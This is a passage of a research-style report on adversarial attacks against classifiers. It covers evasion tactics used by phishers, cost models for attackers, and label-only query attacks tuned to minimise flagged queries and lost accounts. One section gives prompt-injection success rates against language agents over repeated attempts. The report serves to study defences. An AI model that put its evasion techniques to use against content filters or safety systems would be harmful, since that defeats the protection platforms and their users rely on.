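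Perceptual adversarial training uses a broader attack budget to cover unknown attacks. It runs the original and altered images through a trained network and limits the distance between their intermediate values. This distance matches human judgements of similarity better than pixel norms do. A network trained this way gains some robustness to colour and spatial attacks it has never seen. In MultiRobustBench, two such models had the best worst-case ratios, but these were only 3.04 and 3.30, and their clean accuracy was about 72%. The slightly better model was also trained with a penalty for giving different scores to two attacked versions of the same image.

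Broader training can still leave a network vulnerable to changes it was not trained on. Zimmerli and colleagues fine-tuned three ImageNet networks on a training set in which half the images were partly covered by coloured geometric masks. The networks became more robust to masks with new shapes, but not to masks with new colours.

Continual adaptation updates the network when new attacks appear. Training on the latest attack can make the network lose robustness to earlier ones. Talluri's survey describes a 2025 method by Dai and others that adds a penalty on the network's scores during each update, which helped preserve that robustness. They tested it on more than 100 combinations of attacks, all from a fixed list. The method does not guarantee protection against a kind of attack that training has not covered, so a defender is exposed until they discover the new attack and finish retraining.

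## What do real attackers do?

Unlike the attackers in robustness benchmarks, criminals who evade classifiers usually choose their own material, can change it freely as long as it still serves its purpose, and rarely have access to the model. Public evidence about their methods is limited, but almost all of it describes simple tricks rather than the gradient-based attacks used in benchmarks.

### What an attacker is free to change

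*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) sorts attackers into five classes by what they are free to submit. The examples in the table also come from that paper.

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input, with a change that nobody can notice | none found |
| A given input, with any change that preserves its content | an illegal stream of a boxing match that has to pass a copyright filter |
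| Any input that would not make a person suspicious | a disguise that gets a banned visitor past face-recognition cameras and guards |
| Any input with a certain content or function | spam, malware |
| Anything at all | a fake face that unlocks a stolen phone |

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service in which an attacker would have to keep changes to an input invisible, and found no convincing example. People who watch a pirated boxing match want the pirate to succeed and will tolerate a cropped picture, and a malware file only has to run. A subtle change can still be useful because it may take longer to discover and be easier to deny, but an attacker who fails with one can try an obvious change or start from a different input.

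Norm budgets are also a poor proxy for invisibility, which they were meant to represent. If an attacker shifts a photograph sideways by one pixel, hardly anyone will notice, but the change is large in every norm. Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, helped introduce the norm-limited version of the problem in 2014. According to the paper, he and his 2014 co-authors intended it as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped that its solution would carry over to other problems.

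Many papers justify their defences with the example of an attacker who slightly alters a stop sign to make self-driving cars crash. Gilmer and colleagues reply that the same attacker could knock the sign over or put a bag over it, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works on every model. Cars need a safe response to missing signs anyway, because wind can blow them down. They raise similar objections to other popular examples. An altered licence plate that a camera cannot read goes to a human reviewer, and a bank will reverse a payment if the amount does not match the picture of the cheque.

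The simplest attack is to submit ordinary inputs until the classifier gets one wrong. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack, and many defences make it easier because they lower clean accuracy. On clean CIFAR-10 test images, the most robust networks have an error rate of 6.4%, compared with 0.5% for the best ordinary network. If an attacker's photographs resemble those images, the first error should take about 16 attempts on average against the robust networks and 200 against the ordinary one.

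Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors about how much this matters. He argued that a security engineer should care less about how many errors a model makes than about whether attackers can find them easily, repeat them and reuse them on other models. He also thought it unrealistic to assume that an attacker is always or never present. In one of the paper's comparisons, which covered three models, a robust model was the best choice only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

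A network that resists perturbations within a norm bound may still fail against an attacker who isn't held to that bound. Mądry and colleagues had trained a classifier of handwritten digits that nobody had managed to break within its l-infinity bound. When Gilmer and colleagues allowed any change to the background but none to the digit, the network's accuracy fell to 0%. They also drew straight lines across the images at random angles, which took a median of six attempts to cause an error and required no access to the network's weights.

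### Phishing pages that confused a commercial detector

Phishing pages imitate the login pages of well-known brands to steal passwords. Some security companies detect them by comparing a screenshot of the page with the real brand's pages, so phishing is one of the few areas where criminals regularly face image classifiers. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson et al., 2022) examines the records of one such commercial detector, which is made up of image classifiers that each handle a task such as recognizing logos.

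In July 2022 the detector analysed hundreds of thousands of pages. Among those aimed at the 40 most commonly targeted domains, it was uncertain about 9,174 and sent them to human analysts. Two of the researchers looked through screenshots of these pages for possible adversarial examples, and stopped when they had 100 candidates, after reviewing about 4,600 pages. The detector had been uncertain about the other reviewed pages only because they differed from its training data, for instance when a brand had a new logo.

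The 100 candidates relied on crude changes. The most common were restyling the company's name (25 pages), blurring the logo (23) and cropping (20). Sixteen pages left out the company's name and 13 left out the logo. The researchers counted 147 uses in all, which means many pages used more than one tactic. Phishers have used some of these tricks for decades to stop software from reading text in images.

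Apruzzese and colleagues concluded that the phishers were probably guessing, but acknowledged that they could not be certain. It is very hard to tell from a finished page whether its author used a gradient. The way the researchers chose the pages could also have hidden more sophisticated attacks. A page that made the detector confident it was harmless would never have reached the analysts. If a page with changes too small to see had reached them, its screenshot would have looked like an ordinary imitation, with nothing to explain the detector's uncertainty.

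A phishing page also has to fool a person. Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, obtained hundreds of real phishing pages that had evaded a deployed detector's strict threshold. Most were poorly made. They showed 126 people a selection of good and bad ones without saying that the study was about phishing. Some pages fooled nearly everyone, including IT experts, while most participants easily recognized others as fake.

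Phishers therefore belong mostly in the third class of Gilmer and colleagues, since their pages must not look suspicious. Removing a logo may get a page past the detector but make it less convincing to the victim, so phishers have reason to prefer subtle changes, although they do not strictly need them. *Visual obfuscation*, an undated page by the security company Push Security, reports that blurring a phishing page or shifting its colours too slightly for a person to notice can be enough to defeat automated comparison. The company sells protection against such attacks, so its account needs independent support. If it is right, some phishers already use nearly invisible changes, without needing gradients to make them.

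### Classifiers inside larger systems

An attacker who wants to post spam on Facebook has to get past much more than an image classifier. Apruzzese and colleagues, one of whom worked at Facebook's parent company Meta, describe four layers of defence:

1. The first layer looks for automated activity, such as scripts that submit many requests in a short time.
2. The second checks whether the account is fake or stolen.
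3. The third looks for behaviour that differs from that of ordinary users, such as an unusual rate of posting.
4. The fourth examines the content itself, and this is where Facebook uses the kinds of deep networks that researchers usually attack.

A blocked spammer usually cannot tell which layer of defense was responsible. Facebook may remove the post, ban the account, ask for proof that the user is human, or wait before acting. The same post may get different responses at different times. Black-box attacks such as Square Attack would be of little use, since the spammer gets no classifier scores and might lose the account after a few attempts.

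Most research tests simpler situations than those real attackers face. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from the four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only 20% of the papers included experiments on real machine learning systems. Some 63% were about images and 5% were about malware, phishing or network intrusion, even though those three areas have the most obvious attackers.

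A complex system can still be insecure, and sometimes the attacker can ignore the classifier. Apruzzese and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers projected a flat picture of a person in front of a car with automated driving. The car stopped, as its designers intended it to for a human figure. In another case, the attack exploited the step that shrinks an image before classification, so the classifier received a different picture from the one submitted and labelled it correctly.

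### Contests with real detectors

Security companies have run contests that resemble a real attack more closely than a benchmark does. In a 2021 contest, entrants received ten phishing pages and had to alter the code so that seven machine learning detectors gave each page a phishing probability below 0.1. The altered pages had to look the same as the originals in a browser. The change did have to be invisible here, but entrants could rewrite as much of the underlying code as they wanted, so a norm budget would not have described it.

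Apruzzese and colleagues report that four teams got all ten pages past all seven detectors. The winning team, two researchers from the security company Kaspersky, had planned to train a copy of the detectors and attack the copy, but dropped the plan because it needed too many queries, and the contest ranked tied teams by how few they used. They and the third-placed entrant instead relied on their knowledge of how web pages work. The fourth-placed team submitted almost 10,000 queries and probably automated much of its search.

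Contest entrants could see an exact probability after each attempt and try as many times as they liked, which real phishers usually cannot do. But the contest penalized extra queries, which discouraged the automated attacks that academic papers study. The result therefore shows that experts could evade these detectors without gradients, but it is weak evidence about which method criminals would choose.

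Apruzzese and colleagues also describe a malware contest in which participants easily fooled detectors using only expert knowledge, even when the detectors were built with such attacks in mind. Malware authors can hide a file's contents with widely available packing tools, which compress or encrypt the program and unpack it when it runs. Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, consider packing an easier way to get past antivirus software than an attack designed by machine learning.

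### Road signs and commercial cars

Researchers have tested adversarial road signs on real cars since at least 2019. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that printed signs, made without access to the model, consistently fooled a commercial car's sign recognition under real driving conditions. The paper describes this as the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system.

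A broader test, *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), found that published attacks often fail against commercial systems. An attack could succeed every time against one system's handling of certain signs, but the overall success rate across the several systems was much lower than earlier work on academic models had suggested. The researchers think a major reason is spatial memorization, a common design in which the car remembers a sign it has already detected.

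Suppose a car sees a stop sign in 20 video frames, and a sticker has a 95% chance of hiding the sign from the classifier in each one. If the frames were independent and a single detection were enough for the car to remember the sign, the sticker would hide it from the whole system only 36% of the time, since 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36. Neighbouring frames are very similar, so the real figure would be higher. Memory can also help an attacker who wants the car to detect a sign that does not exist. Under the same assumptions, an attack with a 10% chance of success per frame would work at least once in 20 frames about 88% of the time. Accuracy on single images can therefore overstate or understate the robustness of the whole system.

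These tests show that someone could fool a commercial car, but the people who ran them had no criminal motive. Gilmer and colleagues' objection also still applies, because a vandal could more easily remove the sign.

### Documented incidents

Collections of AI incidents include few adversarial examples. In August 2022 the AI Incident Database, a public archive, held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. Apruzzese and colleagues searched it and found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning".

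In 2025, Raff and colleagues examined eight cases that others had presented as real-world attacks on machine learning, most of them from ATLAS, the non-profit MITRE's public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. They counted an attack as real only if it took place outside academic research and the attacker intended harm, and found that many published cases did not qualify. Three of the eight involved leaked or copied data and models, and the other five were attempts to get an input past a classifier.

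| Target | Attacker | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cylance antivirus product | outsiders who informed the company | the detector labelled malicious files harmless |
| Proofpoint spam filter | outsiders who informed the company | one part of the filter failed, but others still worked |
| Face recognition | academics with a printed pattern on a hat | the attack worked on one model and much less well on others |
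| Speaker verification | academics | the system accepted the wrong speaker under specific room conditions |
| Chinese government tax office | criminals | fraudulent invoices worth $77 million |

Only the tax fraud clearly meets both conditions. The criminals used stolen photographs and deepfakes to impersonate other people to a face-recognition system. They didn't need to make small changes to a picture, because they could supply an entirely synthetic face. Raff and colleagues argue that the office had a better remedy than a more robust classifier, which was to require people to register in person and sign invoices with a cryptographic key.

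Cylance is the exception in Raff and colleagues' analysis because they believe a robust model was one of the few workable defences. Antivirus companies sell their products to anyone, so an attacker can buy a copy and study it for as long as they like. The attack was simple. It added text that the product associated with harmless files, an old trick among spammers. The Proofpoint attackers used information that the filter revealed in emails to train a copy of it, then attacked the copy. This is close to laboratory research, and it worked on a commercial product, but Raff and colleagues describe no confirmed criminal use of it in this case.

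Grosse et al., in *When Your AI Becomes a Target*, compiled a database of 32 AI security incidents from earlier and newly collected reports. Many of the incidents happened because organizations had not followed ordinary security and privacy practices. The database covers all kinds of attack on AI systems, so fewer than 32 of the incidents involved evading a classifier.

### What practitioners report

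Interviews suggest that most organizations are not well prepared to recognize an adversarial attack. Kumar and colleagues interviewed 28 organizations, 18 of which had more than 1,000 employees, for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020). Most did not know how to respond to an attack, and their main worry was poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training data. Raff and colleagues report that only six of the 28 were ready to assign staff to building robust models. The sample included no start-ups and unusually many organizations with sensitive security needs, so companies in general were probably even less prepared.

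Later studies had similar findings. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) summarizes a study by Boenisch and colleagues, whose 72 participants had little awareness of security threats to their models because they put functionality first. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), a survey of 139 practitioners by Kathrin Grosse and colleagues, mentions an earlier set of 15 interviews that found evidence of attacks on deployed models, though only rudimentary ones. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, practitioners generally responded "Why do so?" when Grosse's team asked them about countermeasures.

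Security specialists have better-informed reasons for giving adversarial examples a low priority. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, wrote in 2022 that many attacks more common than this one already got past detection, so he saw no reason to deal with it first. In his view, a criminal would spend more effort on engineering a tool that produces varied attacks with no obvious feature in common than on the optimization.

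Low concern may also be justified where attackers have little access to the model. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), also by Grosse and colleagues, suggests this as one explanation, since organizations often give outsiders hardly any access. But Apruzzese and colleagues cite a 2021 study of mobile apps that use machine learning, in which 41% of the apps had no protection for their models. Anyone who downloads such an app can potentially extract the model and attack it with full knowledge of it.

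### Why missing reports prove little

If a detector labels a malicious file harmless, it raises no alarm, and the company may never look at the file again. Even when an analyst finds the file, the analyst can rarely tell from its contents how the attacker made it. Apruzzese and colleagues ended their 2023 conference talk by asking whether real attackers compute gradients, and answered, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

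Companies that discover an attack often keep the details to themselves. Grosse et al. found that published incident reports usually leave out so much about the company and its system that nobody can work out what the attacker wanted. *Position: A taxonomy for reporting and describing AI security incidents* (2024) argues that existing ways of collecting security incidents do not suit AI systems, and proposes a standard way to describe AI security incidents. Some attacks are still documented, and the paper lists malware detectors among the deployed systems that attackers have bypassed.

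The claim that attackers don't use gradients can look better supported than it is because many papers repeat it. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) states that there is no concrete evidence of gradients in any real attack on network intrusion detectors, which look for hostile traffic, but it cites earlier work by Apruzzese and co-authors rather than new observations of attackers. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) cites the same group. Both papers also argue that outsiders cannot see the detector's gradients and usually cannot query it. The 2023 paper adds that attacks are especially impractical against models that keep changing. These arguments make gradient attacks on such systems unlikely, but they do not apply to an antivirus product that an attacker can buy.

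The strongest direct evidence is therefore the set of 100 phishing pages, all from one company in one month of 2022. It is good evidence that simple evasion was common, because the researchers could see it, but much weaker evidence that sophisticated evasion was rare.

### Would stronger classifiers change what attackers do?

Attackers may use simple methods only because simple methods work. A phisher who can get past a detector by blurring a logo has no reason to learn gradient-based attacks. If the detector's owner trained it to handle blurred and missing logos, the phisher would have to try something else. On this view, current attacks reflect how weak the defences are and are a poor guide to the attacks a much better classifier would face.

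Spam gives this argument some support. Gilmer and colleagues show a spam message that consists entirely of an image designed to defeat automatic detection. Spammers clearly adapted to the classifiers they faced, but they did it by changing the kind of input, so a filter that resisted small changes to its usual input would not have stopped them.

Raff and colleagues argue that if a company improves only its ordinary security and the accuracy of its models, adversarial attacks will eventually become the easiest way in. They advise governments, banks and companies whose models many customers use to be the first to prepare, because those targets attract the attackers with the most to gain. They base this forecast on incentives and do not estimate when it might happen. Attackers could instead use stolen accounts or deceive employees, in which case a more robust classifier would not lead to more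 gradient attacks.

Cheaper tools could have the same effect even if defences do not improve. Berlin objected that the engineering costs too much, but language models have become much better at engineering. However, the agents that broke about 19 of the 51 defences in AutoAdvExBench had the source code for every defence, which most criminals would not have. Push Security reports that criminals already use phishing kits to automatically generate endless variations in a page's layout, logos and colours.

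Attackers may be able to run a fairly sophisticated search without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) uses gradients to choose which parts of a file to change, but describes how an attacker without them could make random changes and keep the ones that help. It assumes that the two kinds of attack would otherwise be similar. If so, robustness to gradient-based attacks could also protect against attackers who don't use gradients, provided they make the same kinds of change.

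Gilmer and colleagues point out that the defender has a large advantage if the attacker has to move first. When criminals use a fixed set of tricks, a company can collect examples and retrain its classifier on them. This works for blurred logos and does not require robustness to every possible change. It works less well when attackers design each input against the current model, because they can attack the retrained model too. Mass phishing with a standard kit mostly relies on fixed tricks, while a determined attacker with a copy of an antivirus product can design inputs against that product.

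## How does robust accuracy translate into cost for an attacker?

A benchmark counts the images on which an attack succeeds. Someone trying to get scam adverts past an image filter cares more about what each success costs, and robust accuracy is only one of the things that determine this. A simple model needs four others:

- the fixed cost F of developing the attack
- the cost c of each attempt, such as the time it takes to upload a picture
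- the average penalty d for an attempt that the filter blocks, such as part of the price of a banned account
- the value V of an attempt that gets through

### When attacking pays

Let r be the probability that the filter blocks an attempt. Suppose for now that each attempt uses a new picture and that the outcomes are independent. The attacker has to make at least one attempt, and with probability r it fails and they are back where they started. The expected number of attempts E up to the first success therefore satisfies E = 1 + rE, which gives

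$$E = \frac{1}{1-r}.$$

All of these attempts except the last one fail, so the filter blocks r/(1 − r) of them on average. If the attacker uses the same method for M successes, attacking pays when

$$V > \frac{F}{M} + \frac{c + r\,d}{1-r}.$$

Suppose an upload costs one cent and a picture that gets through earns $2. A replacement account costs $3.50 and lasts for seven blocked pictures, so each blocked picture costs 50 cents. Excluding the fixed cost, each success costs 41 cents if the filter blocks 44% of attempts, $1.46 if it blocks 74% and $4.60 if it blocks 90%. The attack is profitable in the first two cases and loses money in the third.

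The break-even point, again without the fixed cost, is r = (V − c)/(V + d). It depends heavily on the penalty:

| Penalty per blocked picture | Share the filter must block before attacking stops paying |
|---|---|
| none | 99.5% |
| $0.50 | 79.6% |
| $2 | 49.8% |
| $10 | 16.6% |

No network on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard comes close to 99.5% robust accuracy. But if each blocked picture costs the attacker $2, 74% is more than enough. A platform where failed attempts cost attackers money needs a much less robust classifier than one where retries are free.

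The r in this model differs slightly from robust accuracy, which assumes the attacker makes the worst change within the budget. The filter will block attackers more often if their method is poorer, and may block them less often if they ignore the budget. An attacker with a copy of the filter can test pictures on it and upload only those that will get through. The penalty then drops out of the formula, and each attempt takes a little computing time. Anyone who can buy the antivirus product they want to evade is in this position, and higher robust accuracy only makes their search longer.

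The fixed cost is close to zero for a phisher who blurs a logo, which may be one reason crude tricks are so common. It is much higher for an attack tailored to an unusual defence, though the AutoAdvExBench results suggest it may be falling for attackers who have the defence's code. Reuse spreads the fixed cost over more successes, so an attack that costs $10,000 to develop adds $1,000 to the cost of each success if it works ten times and 10 cents if it works 100,000 times.

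### An attacker with many inputs to choose from

The table applies the formula for E to several levels of robust accuracy. It assumes the attacker always finds a successful change when one exists and can move on to another image when none exists.

| Robust accuracy | Average number of images tried | Chance of a success within 10 images | Images needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44% (2017 network) | 1.8 | over 99.9% | 4 |
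| 74% (best on RobustBench) | 3.8 | 95% | 10 |
| 90% | 10 | 65% | 29 |
| 99% | 100 | 10% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 1% | 2,995 |

The field took seven years to raise robust accuracy from 44% to 74%, which roughly doubled the average number of images this attacker must try to get one success. MeanSparse scored 75.3% before a stronger attack lowered its score. At 75.3%, the attacker would need an average of 4.0 images instead of 3.8 and would have a 94% chance of at least one success within ten.

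The attacker's effort depends on the share of images that remain vulnerable. Halving that share doubles the effort, whether robust accuracy rises from 50% to 75% or from 99% to 99.5%. A gain of one percentage point therefore adds very little effort at 44%, but at 98% it doubles the average number of images an attacker must try to find a vulnerable one, from 50 to 100.

An attacker who submits unaltered photographs to the best robust network needs about 16 attempts to get an error. A complete white-box attack, which requires computing gradients, reduces that to 3.8, a factor of about four. Against an ordinary network with 99.5% clean accuracy, it reduces the number of attempts by a factor of 200, because the first attacked image nearly always works.

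An attacker who can tolerate visible changes can also easily cut the number of attempts by altering the image more. The wide CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under PGD falls from 71.0% at 4/255 to 45.8% at 8/255, even when it is trained separately for each budget, so the attacker needs 1.8 images on average instead of 3.4.

### An attacker who needs one particular input

These averages don't apply to an attacker who needs to get one specific photograph past a filter, because that photograph is either vulnerable or not. Against the best CIFAR-10 network, a randomly assigned image has about a 26% chance of being vulnerable. If the attacker's search is thorough, repeating it a hundred times leaves the chance of success at about 26%, while an attacker who could switch images would almost certainly succeed within a hundred searches.

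Robust accuracy affects this attacker's chance of success more than the cost of an attack. With 99% robust accuracy, 99 out of 100 such attackers fail no matter how much they spend, as long as they stay within the perturbation budget. In practice, they can often get around these restrictions by cropping the picture, photographing the object again or making a larger change. Each new photograph is a new input on which the attack may succeed, but two photographs of the same object are probably more alike than two random test images, so a second attempt helps less than the formula for independent attempts predicts.

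### Do repeated attempts succeed independently?

Many real targets fall between these two cases. Suppose attempts succeed 10% of the time on average over ten targets. If every target has the same 10% chance of giving way to each attempt, an attacker with ten attempts at one target succeeds 65% of the time. If one target always gives way and the other nine never do, the average for a single attempt is still 10%, but ten attempts also succeed only 10% of the time. In general, if the success probability p varies between targets and attempts on any one target are independent,

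$$\mathbb{E}\big[1-(1-p)^k\big] \;\le\; 1-\big(1-\mathbb{E}[p]\big)^k,$$

so a calculation from the average single-attempt rate overstates what k attempts achieve.

The best published data on repeated attempts concern language agents, programs in which a language model reads web pages, emails or files and takes actions. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in that material. Unlike attacks on image classifiers, these attacks have no perturbation budget, and an agent can respond differently to the same input at different times. The data are useful here only for testing whether attempts are independent.

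The AI developer Anthropic published one such set in November 2025 as a chart in *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*. Willison (2025) wrote out the values in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*. The "if independent" columns are calculated from the single-attempt rates.

| Model | 1 attempt | Within 10 | Within 10, if independent | Within 100 | Within 100, if independent |
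|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% | 38% | 63.0% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.3% | 41.9% | 53% | 72.4% | over 99.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.3% | 51.1% | 58% | 85.6% | over 99.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 12.6% | 58.2% | 74% | 87.8% | over 99.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.5% | 60.7% | 74% | 92.0% | over 99.9% |

Treating attempts as independent is reasonably accurate for ten attempts on Opus 4.5 but inaccurate for a hundred. Of the cases where the first ten attempts failed, only 44% had a successful attack in the next ninety. That is a success rate of about 0.65% per attempt, down from 4.7% at the start.

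The Opus 4.5 figures fit a simple model in which attacks always fail in 37% of cases and each attempt on the rest has a 7.5% chance of success. It predicts success rates of 4.7%, 34% and 63% for one, ten and a hundred attempts. The fit doesn't prove that any case is immune, since two adjustable numbers can easily fit three data points. For the other four models, the same method predicts a ten-attempt rate that is four to eleven points too high, so their vulnerability probably varies more gradually from case to case. Attempts may also be similar, so that one failure makes the next more likely.

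The single-attempt rates are high partly because of how the testers chose the attacks. According to Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.5, the safety report published with the model, the security company Gray Swan collected the benchmark's attacks from a competition with thousands of expert participants and kept the ones that worked on several models. A typical attacker's first attempt would presumably succeed less than 4.7% of the time.

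Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, allows a more direct test. For attacks that testers had refined over many attempts, it gives both the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios in which at least one did. These are the results with extended reasoning switched on and no extra safeguards:

| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts | Scenarios with a success | Expected if independent |
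|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 27 |
| Operating a computer | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 9 |
| Browsing the web | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 41 |

About 15 of the 2,800 attempts on the computer tasks succeeded, all in the same scenario. In each of the other thirteen scenarios, all 200 attempts failed. This resembles attacking a fixed image on a fixed network, where success depends almost entirely on the target.

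The average success rate per attempt can even rank systems wrongly for an attacker who keeps trying. On the same computer tasks, attempts against the older Opus 4.8 succeeded 7.14% of the time with extended reasoning and 6.21% without it. But at least one attempt succeeded in nine of the 14 scenarios without extended reasoning, compared with only seven with it.

The Opus 5 card also has figures from a newer benchmark with 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% of the time within fifteen. If attempts were independent, the fifteen-attempt rate would be about 3%, or anywhere from 2.2% to 3.7% allowing for the rounding of 0.2%. The comparison is clearer for GPT-5.6 Sol, where the success rate was 3.1% with one attempt and 20.0% within fifteen, while independence would give 38%. These figures can't be compared with the 63% for Opus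 4.5, which came from an earlier benchmark that Anthropic retired once its models scored near the maximum. The attacks were a fixed set that nobody had adapted to Opus 5, so a determined attacker could probably do better.

In all of these cases, each failure makes success on the next attempt less likely. In the simple model of Opus 4.5, ten failures raise the chance that a case resists every attack from 37% to 56% and lower the next attempt's chance of success from 4.7% to 3.3%. An attacker who can switch targets easily should therefore do so, while one who needs a particular target faces worse odds with each failure. Willison, however, concludes that people who build such systems should design them on the assumption that a motivated attacker will eventually get through.

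### The price of searching with queries

An attacker who has no copy of an image classifier has to search by submitting images, and each submission is a query. Several attacks need only the final label. They mostly work as follows:

1. Choose a direction in which to change the image, and move along it until the label changes.
2. Use a binary search to find the boundary, the point on that line where the answer switches.
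3. Adjust the direction and check whether the boundary is now closer to the original image.
4. Repeat until the remaining change is small enough.

The first attack of this type needed more than 100,000 queries to find small changes reliably. Later ones needed 10 to 1,000 times fewer, and researchers came to judge such attacks by how many queries they used in total.

Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that the total leaves out the main expense. Someone who uploads a thousand holiday pictures arouses no suspicion, but a few images that the filter flags as pornographic can get the account suspended. They therefore write the cost as

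$$\text{cost} = Q_{\text{total}}\,c_0 + Q_{\text{flagged}}\,c_{\text{flagged}},$$

where Q_total is the number of queries, Q_flagged is the number that the classifier puts in the class the attacker wants to escape, and c_flagged is much larger than c₀. These two costs correspond to d and c in the model above.

They counted both kinds of query for attacks on an ordinary ImageNet ResNet-50. The figures are the medians needed to get the change down to 8/255 in l-infinity or 10 in l2. (An l2 change of 10, spread evenly over a full-sized image, moves each value by about 6.6 levels.)

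| Attack | Norm | Total queries | Flagged queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| RayS | l-infinity | 328 | 244 |
| HopSkipJump | l-infinity | 3,591 | 1,789 |
| HopSkipJump | l2 | 1,752 | 953 |
| Sign-OPT | l2 | 2,873 | 1,528 |
| Boundary | l2 | 4,555 | 3,843 |
| OPT | l2 | 9,731 | 4,975 |

At least half of the queries were flagged in every case. RayS needs by far the fewest queries because it tries only changes that move every pixel value up or down by the same amount, and it reverses the direction for a whole rectangle of pixels at once. It cannot find very small changes, but most attackers don't need them.

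### Fewer flagged queries

The paper's title comes from a puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg can fall without breaking. With plenty of eggs, a binary search takes the fewest drops. Someone with a single egg has to start at the bottom and go up one floor at a time.

An attacker can reduce the number of flagged queries by making more queries in total. To locate the boundary to within a thousandth of the distance between a harmless image and the forbidden one, a binary search takes about ten queries, of which about five are flagged. Moving from the harmless image towards the forbidden one in steps of that size can take 1,000 queries, but only the last one is flagged. A compromise is to take large steps until the first flag, go back one step and continue in small ones. This needs at most about 63 queries, two of which are flagged.

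Debenedetti and colleagues built this search into RayS and also stopped some searches early, once the boundary was clearly closer than before. On three test tasks, the modified attack reached 8/255 with 103 to 181 flagged queries, less than half as many as the original needed, but it made two to three times as many harmless queries. A version with the two-stage search needed fewer queries of both kinds than the original.

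They then attacked a commercial detector of sexual images that anyone can query for a fee. The service accepts only ordinary image files, whose colour values are whole numbers, so the search could not make very fine adjustments. To get the median change down to 32/255, the modified attack needed 311 queries, of which 79 were flagged, and the original RayS needed 225, of which 172 were flagged. A change of 32/255 is four times the usual CIFAR-10 budget and is visible, but people can still tell what the picture shows.

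Debenedetti and colleagues converted flags into accounts using the published rules of Facebook's owner, Meta, which restrict an account for a day after seven violations. At seven flags per account, the modified attack uses 12 accounts and the original uses 25. At the invented price of $3.50 per account, one image costs $42 with the modified attack and $87.50 with the original. Neither would be worthwhile for a single upload worth $2, but the attacker pays for the search only once if the same altered image can be posted repeatedly. The cheaper attack would break even after 21 uploads, provided the platform hasn't blocked that exact image by then.

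Avoiding flags is far more expensive for l2 attacks. The modified HopSkipJump reduced flagged queries on ImageNet from 953 to about 610 but increased harmless ones from about 800 to more than a million. That saves money only if a flagged query costs at least 3,300 times as much as a harmless one. Debenedetti and colleagues estimate from Facebook's and Twitter's rules that the real ratio is between 1,000 and 10,000, so the modified attack may or may not save money. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) criticizes earlier attacks of this type for treating harmless queries as free, and presents attacks that take the cost ratio as an input.

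### What robustness adds to the query bill

All these query counts are for classifiers without adversarial training. Nearly every image has a small change that succeeds against an ordinary network, but many have none against a robust one. An attacker who sees only labels cannot tell whether no such change exists or the search just needs more queries, and so will waste queries on resistant images before giving up.

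If a successful search takes q flagged queries and the attacker gives up after B, the average cost of a success is

$$q + B\,\frac{r}{1-r}.$$

RayS needs 244 flagged queries for a successful attack, which uses up 35 accounts at seven flags each if no image resists. If the attacker gives up on an image after 500 flagged queries and 60% of images resist, each success takes 994 flags and 142 accounts. If 90% resist, it takes 4,744 flags and 678 accounts. These figures assume that the vulnerable images on a robust network are as easy to attack as those on an ordinary one. Those on a robust network are probably harder to attack, since adversarial training tends to push the boundary further away, so the true numbers may be higher.

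Robustness and penalties therefore multiply each other's effect. At 60% robust accuracy, an attacker with a private copy of the model needs 2.5 times as much computing time, while an attacker without one can lose more than a hundred accounts. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that defences against black-box attacks should report the number of flagged queries an attacker needs, which would measure this combined effect directly.

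### Attacks made on a substitute

An attacker can avoid most queries with a transfer attack, which means making adversarial examples on a different network and hoping that they also fool the target. The attacker then risks being flagged only when submitting the finished image.

Attacks developed on a substitute network succeed less often than attacks developed on the target itself. Against the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, an attacker who can choose among images needs an average of 2.0 attempts when working on the network itself and 2.8 when working on an independently trained copy. Keeping the weights secret therefore adds only about 40% to the number of attempts in this case, though the copy is an unusually good substitute because it has the same design and training method as the target.

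An attack's success rate depends on the substitute network used to make it. In tests on ordinarily trained ImageNet networks, *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) found that attacks made on ConvNeXt networks transferred best and that vision transformers were the hardest targets. Attacks also transferred somewhat less well between networks of different types. An attacker who can't guess the target's architecture should therefore expect a lower success rate than one who can.

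Training a substitute to imitate the target usually works better than using an unrelated network, but the attacker then needs the target's answers for a varied set of examples, including forbidden ones that the filter will flag. Biggio and colleagues needed only 100 labelled files to train a substitute for the PDF detector they attacked, while imitating a large image classifier would presumably take many more. An attacker can also start with a transferred image and use queries only to correct it.

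### Monitoring sequences of queries

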